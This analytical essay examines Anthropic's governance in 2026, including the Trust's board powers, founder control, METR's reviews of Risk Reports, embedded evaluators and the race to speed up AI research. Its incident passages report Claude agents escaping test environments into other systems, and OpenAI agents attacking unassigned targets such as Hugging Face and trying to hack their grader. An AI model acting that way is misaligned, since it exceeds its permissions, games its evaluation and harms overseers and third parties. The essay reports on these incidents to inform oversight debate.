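Suppose Anthropic's management wants to release a new model that would bring in billions of dollars. The four directors chosen by the Trust think the safeguards are too weak, and the other three disagree.

Management makes most release decisions under the scaling policy, so the four directors would have to step in to stop the model's release. But the board oversees management and chooses the chief executive. If it voted 4–3 to hold the model back, management would have to obey or find a way to reverse the decision.

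| Who wants to reverse it | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Public shareholders | Sell their shares or complain, but not remove the four directors |
| Amazon, Google and other partners | Apply pressure through their contracts, but not vote |
| The co-founders alone | Replace the other three directors, who already agree with them |
| The trustees | Remove the four directors and elect new ones |
| The co-founders and employees together | Overrule the Trust |

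An investor could also sue the directors for holding back a dangerous model, but would have a hard case. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and holding back such a model would clearly serve its public purpose.

Management's remaining options are persuasion and the override. It could try to persuade the trustees that their directors had made a mistake, or it might need to persuade only one director, whose switch would turn a 4–3 defeat into a 4–3 win. Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement, so the trustees can't fill all four entirely as they choose.

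If persuasion failed, the founders could turn to the employees. OpenAI's experience suggests how that might go. Its board had the legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023, but he was back four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* that most of the directors who had removed him were then leaving the board.

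Anthropic's investors have less power than OpenAI's had, because they can't vote out the Trust's directors and don't control the general vote. Its employees have more power than OpenAI's had, because they could reverse the Trust's decision through a legal vote, without a revolt, if the founders agreed. This would be more orderly than what happened at OpenAI, but a united company could still overrule its overseers.

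An empty board seat would help management. With three directors on each side and the tie-break rule in force in October, Amodei could have released the model without persuading anyone.

The Trust is strongest when Anthropic is divided. If several founders or a large part of the staff shared the directors' doubts, the block would probably hold, because management would struggle to get the votes for an override and a public fight could be very damaging. The block would be most likely to fail if nearly everyone at Anthropic except the Trust's directors were convinced that the model was safe. The majority would sometimes be right, but an outside check exists partly for cases where everyone inside a company has made the same mistake.

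### How independent the Trust is

Anthropic calls the Trust independent, but a trustee can be financially independent of the company and still depend on it for other things, such as information.

The Trust does well at limiting its trustees' financial conflicts of interest. They have no stake in the company, so they don't get richer when it releases a model. But this protection doesn't cover the directors, who make the company's decisions. Anthropic's own explanation in 2023 listed paying directors in shares among the things that tie them to stockholders.

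A majority of the existing trustees appoints each new trustee. Management has no formal veto, but the trustees must consult it first and give a board committee advance notice of appointments. Because the company chose the first trustees and trustees choose their own successors, they may keep choosing people the company likes. Trustees also serve one-year terms, so one who becomes a nuisance needs the support of colleagues within a year to stay on.

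The trustees have fairly broad rights to information. Morley and colleagues say the trustees can request anything reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, although the company can refuse to protect confidential customer information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But the trustees have to know what to ask for, and the people who know most about Anthropic's models work for its management. The trustees also don't oversee the company full-time, and at least two of the four in office in October ran other organisations.

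Outside accounts differ on what the Trust can do. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy.

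The trustees can't order Anthropic to cancel a release, apart from their veto over some risk decisions under the scaling policy, but they can elect directors who would cancel it and remove directors who refuse to. This power is strong but slow to use. The Trust took months to replace a single director, while a company can release a model in an afternoon.

### Governance experts and AI safety experts

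In October, the trust had four trustees and one vacant position. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only original trustee left. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

Turnover among trustees has been quick. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had joined the Trust. By late October he was no longer on Fortune's list of trustees. Frequent turnover makes it harder for a part-time body to build up knowledge of a fast-changing company.

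Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This criticism is hard to dismiss because Anthropic has said since 2023 that the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke fit the last three areas well, and Stubbs is a scientist who advises the government on national security. But none of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety, and the Trust has lacked a leading specialist in the field since Christiano left.

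Anthropic's defenders can reply that trustees need to choose directors, not evaluate models, and that people who have run large institutions should be good at this. But the directors the trustees have chosen have similar backgrounds, in entertainment, finance, software and medicine. Narasimhan's experience of running a drug company is relevant, since drug companies have to prove that their products are safe before selling them. Much of the board's expertise in AI still comes from Dario Amodei, whose decisions the other directors are supposed to check.

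The reply also overlooks the trustees' newer role in scrutinising risk reports. A trustee who can't judge a technical argument must rely on someone who can. The trustees may use the company's resources to get help, but the simplest improvement would be to give the fifth position to an AI safety researcher with no ties to Anthropic.

Critics on the left object to the trustees' ties to national security. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) argues that Fontaine's position gives the national security establishment a say in the company without having to buy it. Another trustee, Stubbs, also has government ties, as a member of an advisory group called JASON. Two of the four trustees can't appoint a director alone, and Anthropic has always said that it wanted this expertise. But Jacobin is right that having no financial interest doesn't make trustees neutral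 about everything else.

### The case for founder control

The main defence of the founders' special share is that it protects the mission from investors. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, people familiar with the plan said it would help shield the founders from pressure by outside shareholders.

A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post described a realistic danger, in which an investor who thinks safety is holding back Anthropic's profits buys enough stock to take control, replaces the managers, waits for the price to rise and then sells. Under today's structure, the investor couldn't take control, because buying every Class A share would give them only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's four directors.

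Founder control is also common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which often keeps founders in charge. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares, and no outside trust elects most of its board. By the relative standard, Anthropic's arrangement is better than that of an ordinary founder-controlled company, and the reviewers' B for governance seems fair.

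But the founders still face commercial pressure, even though shareholders can't vote them out. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and it needs enormous revenue to meet them. The founders may also want to beat their rivals for reasons unrelated to the share price. The Class F share protects whatever they decide, whether that is holding back a dangerous model or releasing it.

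Some way of overruling the Trust is probably necessary. A handful of people who choose their own successors could make terrible decisions, and it would be dangerous if nobody could correct them. Even Stein-Perlman did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible. But it is hard to find someone suitable to hold the override. Investors would have a financial motive to use it against safety. The founders and employees have mixed motives, which is better, but the founders include the executives whom the Trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

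## Who checks Anthropic's own safety claims

The trustees, like legislators and customers, learn about the dangers of Anthropic's models mainly from the company. In 2026 Anthropic began letting outsiders examine its evidence more closely. The main one is METR, a nonprofit evaluator that reviews parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR has found real faults in those reports, and six of its staff now work inside the company. But Anthropic still sets most of the terms, and it has kept much of the important evidence from the public.

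### How one claim reached the public

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its scaling policy sets the threshold for automated research at a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

Under the policy, Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The company then cuts what it wants to keep from the public, such as trade secrets or details that could help someone cause harm. It has to disclose every cut and tries to give a short reason for each.

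In August, Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version than in the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

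Anthropic can fairly reply that the public sentence matched its best guess. But most readers would have taken it to mean that the company was safely under the line, when the people who wrote it thought the company might be over. METR made this doubt public on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models in question.

The policy gives Anthropic choices at most stages of an outside review:

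| Stage | What the policy requires | What Anthropic decides |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a review | A full review if a report covers "highly capable" models and has significant redactions, or a review if the Trust requests one | Whether a model counts as highly capable |
| Choosing the reviewer | Relevant expertise, no conflicts of interest and the Trust's approval | Whom to propose, and which sections each reviewer sees |
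| Timing | Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days | Whether to go ahead before the comments arrive |
| Cuts to the reviewer's copy | Only cuts that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights | Very little |
| Cuts to the public copy | Anthropic discloses each cut, and the reviewer comments on whether the cuts are reasonable | What to remove |

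The rule on when a review is compulsory is partly circular, because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated research. When the company wrote that it was still below a factor of two, it in effect also decided that no outsider had to check that statement. Anthropic asked METR to check it anyway, and the Trust could have demanded a review, so the circularity did no harm this time.

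The timing of outside reviews may be a bigger weakness. Management normally approves a report before reviewers receive it, so the reviewers' criticism can embarrass the company but may come too late to change its decision. Anthropic says it will try to get reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. By then the company's models had passed most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule much out. As METR explains in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

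The most important question in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. Five employees initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

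This was wrong because one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) listed the miscount as a significant issue. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

METR also thought the survey was biased towards reassuring answers. Anthropic had put the key question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, and had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the five employees were strongly pressured, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. METR also doubted that employees could judge the effects of AI on their own work, since its earlier experiments with programmers had found that people are poor at this.

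Still, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but the survey could not have established it. Sixteen employees who each thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as sixteen who thought it was 1%, so Anthropic would have published the same sentence about an alarming model as about a fairly safe one. If the company used the same survey on a more dangerous model, the good result with Opus 4.6 would be no reason to trust the survey.

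METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of evidence outside the original report. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have months of public use to draw on. If METR had relied only on the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

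METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic treated the risk as low because the model could not fully automate research. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran and analysed all the experiments, while people only chose the direction.

Anthropic gave METR more information than it gave the public, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used the model. METR found that this information meaningfully strengthened the case for low risk, but not enough. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "below 1%", as well as measurements that would reveal faster progress earlier.

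Anthropic also had a general right to veto METR's review. To its credit, it neither used the veto nor cut anything, but a reviewer who knows that a client can block publication may soften the text without being asked. METR said it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. On 8 May it published two versions of the review, one of which allowed for the correction it expected Anthropic to make. METR tells readers to use the version that does not. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

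### METR moves in

The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's tests for scheming in the July Index and credited the company with committing to third-party audits. But it found that leading companies' safety frameworks, including Anthropic's, sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits". OpenAI led in risk assessment partly because it worked with a more varied group of outside testers.

Anthropic has gone further since those reviews. In September, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR this access.

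Six METR employees became embedded evaluators at Anthropic. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company can't veto what they publish, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplied equipment and desks, and that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also uses the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with several other organisations.

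METR had already begun assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on computing power, headcount, benchmark results and AI use.

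Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration.

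Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

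Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, since a company worried about a race should not publish information that speeds up its competitors. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the details that would help rivals are often the ones outsiders need to judge the danger. People therefore still have to trust someone, but METR's access lets them trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and independent.

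### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's promise on 12 September by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff with continuing access | Six Apollo Research staff for four months, a Transluce team for six weeks, and others |
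| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | What each agreed investigation needs |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive information, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | METR can say whether its findings depend on redacted evidence | Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

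Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. It accepted an awkward condition that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently (Apollo Research's explanation, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the evaluators can say so. The condition protects them from repeating office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal.

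Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions of its work an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrower job of reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

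Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. By the relative standard, Anthropic does better on access. OpenAI's arrangement has the advantage that four organisations with different methods are less likely than one to miss a problem. OpenAI also lets METR search for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) and lets METR set its own priorities within that run.

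### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too many ties to Anthropic and too few staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

METR discloses some of the ties itself. It says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have to withdraw, yet such relationships are apparently normal in this small field.

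The links through funders are less direct. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. According to Gyges, that foundation's main funders are investors in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR later received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects there was a tacit understanding that this money would reach METR, but admits having no proof. A chain of grants is weak evidence that anyone influenced a finding.

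METR takes no cash from AI companies and was not paid for its work at Anthropic, but it does accept free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that these tokens are worth a lot of money. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the ones from Anthropic mostly for data analysis. An evaluator has to run the models, so free use is hard to avoid entirely, but it would be better if someone other than the AI company paid.

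Anthropic's policy addresses part of the objection. The people who review a Risk Report, and their superiors, must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a family member, romantic partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. These rules are fairly strict, but they allow friendships and past relationships, and outsiders can't see how Anthropic applied them to METR.

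METR's conduct is the best evidence against the claim that it can't meaningfully check Anthropic. It published the miscounted survey answer while Anthropic still had a veto, and in November it said publicly that Anthropic might already have crossed its own threshold. A captured reviewer would probably have done neither. But in both cases METR agreed that the risk was low, so it has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to release.

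Sharing Anthropic's outlook could help or hurt METR's judgement. People who have spent years worrying about AI catastrophe may notice dangers that an ordinary auditor would miss, but they may also be slow to question an assumption they share with Anthropic's staff, such as the idea that careful people should be building these systems at all.

Gyges's complaints about staffing and authority are harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Six people can investigate a few important questions well, but they can't watch the whole company. Anthropic could also end METR's access, whereas banks can't expel their supervisors. The embarrassment of doing so gives METR some protection, but less than a law would.

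A more independent auditor would face another problem. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against established rules, but METR has to help invent the rules while it does the audit, and most of the people qualified to do this know each other. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that many researchers can argue over it, which Anthropic's redactions prevent.

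### Break-ins and escapes

Some incidents have tested Anthropic's precautions without the company's agreement. In October, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) that Anthropic had confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. The company said the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or conversations with Claude.

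Anthropic also said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Some scepticism is reasonable because a security startup gains from a dramatic story, but a real attacker wouldn't follow the bounty's rules. The intrusion is poor evidence of how well Anthropic protects its model weights, which the scaling policy treats as most important. It does show that a small outside team could quickly find a weakness in Anthropic's ordinary office systems.

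The other incidents are more relevant to loss of control. Claude agents left the environments where Anthropic was testing them and entered other systems. OpenAI has disclosed similar incidents with its own agents. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed "misconfiguration", but later backed away from that explanation.

The difference matters because a misconfigured test needs better settings, while an agent that breaks into systems nobody told it to enter may need different training. Legislators first heard the more reassuring account from Anthropic, the only party in a position to know. An embedded evaluator with access to the records could have checked that account before Anthropic sent the letter. Under Amodei's September promise, the evaluators' duties include reporting incidents.

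These incidents also support the case for access during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier. The risk also depends on things that a test of the finished model can't measure, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use.

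The European Commission may soon examine the matter using powers that don't depend on Anthropic's consent. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If so, the Commission could have no power over the experiments that went wrong.

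## How Anthropic takes part in the race for capability

While Anthropic's chief executive was campaigning for the whole industry to slow down, METR published its estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic has almost certainly helped speed up the race it warns about. It has also voluntarily given up some speed, though far less than it says the whole industry should.

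### How a careful company speeds up a race

Suppose a careful company releases the best programming model on the market. A rival had planned three more months of testing for its next model, but now it loses customers every week it waits. It cuts the testing short, or spends more on training to make the following model competitive. The first company has unintentionally made its rival less careful. The first company's safeguards do little to prevent this, because customers choose a model mostly for what it can do.

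The release also earns money, which buys computing power (compute) for training and experiments. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls this a flywheel and estimates that Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic's growth has since slowed. Mowshowitz puts it at 45% for the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would still more than quadruple revenue if it held for a year.

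Most recently, AI systems have begun to do part of the research. A better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, which puts more pressure on rivals and brings in more revenue.

A company can stop one of these steps while the others continue. If it doesn't release a model to the public, rivals feel less commercial pressure and the company earns less, but its own researchers can still use the model to build a successor.

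### What Anthropic told its early supporters

Some early supporters believed that Anthropic had ruled out advancing the frontier. The written evidence for this is weaker than the reported conversations.

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic said it had chosen to hold back the first Claude, but it did not promise to hold back later models. It also warned that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the best. An investor who read this could reasonably have expected restraint from Anthropic, but not a binding commitment to it.

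The stronger version of Anthropic's reported commitment not to advance the frontier comes from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, according to someone who read his comment before it was removed. The independent writer Gwern Branwen recalled discussing the matter with Dario Amodei at some length in late October 2022. Branwen understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and let someone else go first. One of the company's critics says that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested early in Anthropic, had the same impression.

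Some Anthropic employees later gave a different account. When someone asked them about it at a social event, they said it had never been an explicit commitment and was more like the company's priorities at the time.

These similar recollections are decent evidence that Amodei said something of the kind, but weaker evidence that he made a promise, because none includes his exact words. A listener can also easily mistake a current strategy for a permanent policy.

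Anthropic's first public models fit Branwen's version. Claude 2 could read longer texts than most rivals but was substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, does not fit, because Anthropic presented it as advancing the frontier. GPT-4 was almost a year old by then, so Anthropic had not jumped far ahead of a newly released rival model. But it had stopped waiting for others to go first, and its later models have routinely advanced the frontier.

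If Anthropic had such a policy, it abandoned it without clearly saying so. If it didn't, at least two prominent supporters misunderstood something that mattered a great deal to them. Emails, meeting notes or investor presentations from 2021 and 2022 could show which is true. Amodei now argues for being in front because he thinks a leading company has more influence on others, though he concedes in his November essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

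### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

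Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Other measurements also show rapid change. Anthropic compared how Claude and its human researchers chose what to do next at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The same article reports that Claude 3 Opus could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes. Since then, the length of task that AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, rather than every seven months as before.

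The 26% figure is Claude's share of the work, not the gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). METR's estimate of roughly twice the old pace is higher, which makes sense if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This is a possibility more than a forecast, because much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, and research also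 involves choosing which problems are worth working on.

Anthropic says it expects its measurements would change if the industry coordinated on a slower pace. If developers agreed to slow down and Claude's share of the research kept growing just as quickly, the agreement would probably be failing to address one of the main causes of the acceleration.

### Compute contracts and the business plan

A securities filing of 2 November put Anthropic's long-term spending commitments at about $895 billion, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of about $17 billion a quarter. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the share sale, so it is relying on growth to pay for most of the rest.

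These contracts make slowing down more expensive. A company that paused for a year would earn less from new models but would still owe money for data centres. The contracts could also help it get through the pause if it used the computers to serve existing customers or do safety research. Anthropic has not said how much of the spending it could redirect or postpone.

Developers use compute to improve algorithms as well as to build bigger models. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have recently contributed more than anything else to the growth in capabilities. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

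The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the compute deals among reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to slowing down, along with its work on custom chips, the 26% figure and its heavy internal spending on speeding up research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Amodei's long reply, in which he described all four as ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. That is a fair point about whether he was being hypocritical when the company made those decisions, but a poor answer to what the company will do next, because the contracts still push it to grow.

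Critics also cite the share filing of 26 October, which came six weeks after Amodei's call. Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the filing warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Prospectuses have to warn investors about anything that could hurt the business, so a warning about falling behind doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic plans to race. But investors who take the warning seriously will expect the company to pursue recursive self-improvement.

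Kaplan wrote in December that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement "without human oversight". His position and the filing are compatible if people keep control while AI does more and more of the research. Amodei similarly distinguishes ordinary use of AI in research from "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. In practice, though, a company could move gradually from the first to the second while people still formally approve work they no longer understand.

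Calvin also lists a remark Anthropic made after six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Anthropic said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled this better. In his November essay, he contradicts the remark by saying that a company can still influence its rivals to some extent without leading. If that is true, Anthropic should be able to do good safety work from second place, though perhaps with less influence.

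### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Anthropic's Mythos model advanced a dangerous capability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical improvement in finding flaws was less clear. An attacker needs both skills, because they have to find a flaw before they can exploit it.

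Anthropic had therefore brought one dangerous ability forward by roughly seven months, if the trend would otherwise have continued. It had also shown every competitor that the ability was possible. Withholding the model from the public could limit misuse but could not reverse either effect.

The same case is some of the best evidence for Anthropic's restraint. The company delayed releasing a model that customers would probably have paid a lot for, and gave defenders a head start. Amodei says the delay was one of the choices that cost the company commercially and had strong safety benefits. According to EM360Tech (2026), Anthropic warned in June that other companies could have models of this class within six to 12 months, perhaps without strong enough safeguards against misuse. A head start is especially valuable if attackers will soon have similar tools.

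The restriction was fairly short for this class of model. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The delay of about two months helped with patching software, though it is hard to say how much revenue Anthropic gave up. Mowshowitz accepts that the safety decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thinks legitimate outside considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

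Anthropic handled the release carefully, but whether to build the model was a separate decision. Once a company has trained a model that turns out to be unusually good at hacking, a thief could steal it even if the company restricts access. The case for building it depends on whether rivals were close to building something similar.

### The proposal to slow down together

Anthropic's public position on the pace of AI changed quickly in 2026. On 4 June it wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could keep up. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* adds that the agreement would need to be independently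 verifiable, particularly in the United States and China.

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

By September, Amodei thought it was necessary to pace the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI platform Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take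 over much of the internet.

He asked for more time to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm that developers had done so. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. The November essay turned this into proposals for legislation. The main measures, and what Anthropic will do without waiting for others, are:

| Measure | Anthropic alone | With rivals or governments |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Already started | Governments require them at every frontier developer |
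| Waiting period before a new model helps improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | At first perhaps 60 to 90 days, set by law |
| Later start to training | At least six weeks for the next model | Common limits on the pace of progress |
| Blocking models that become too capable for their safeguards | No general promise | Power for the government to stop training or deployment |
| Pausing frontier development | Only if its leaders stop believing AI can be built safely | Verified agreement between several developers and countries |

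One of these requests is awkward for Anthropic because it closely resembles the pause commitment that the company dropped in February. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei's call for blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Anthropic can consistently favour a rule that applies to everyone and refuse to follow it alone, but it is now asking the government to require what it once promised voluntarily.

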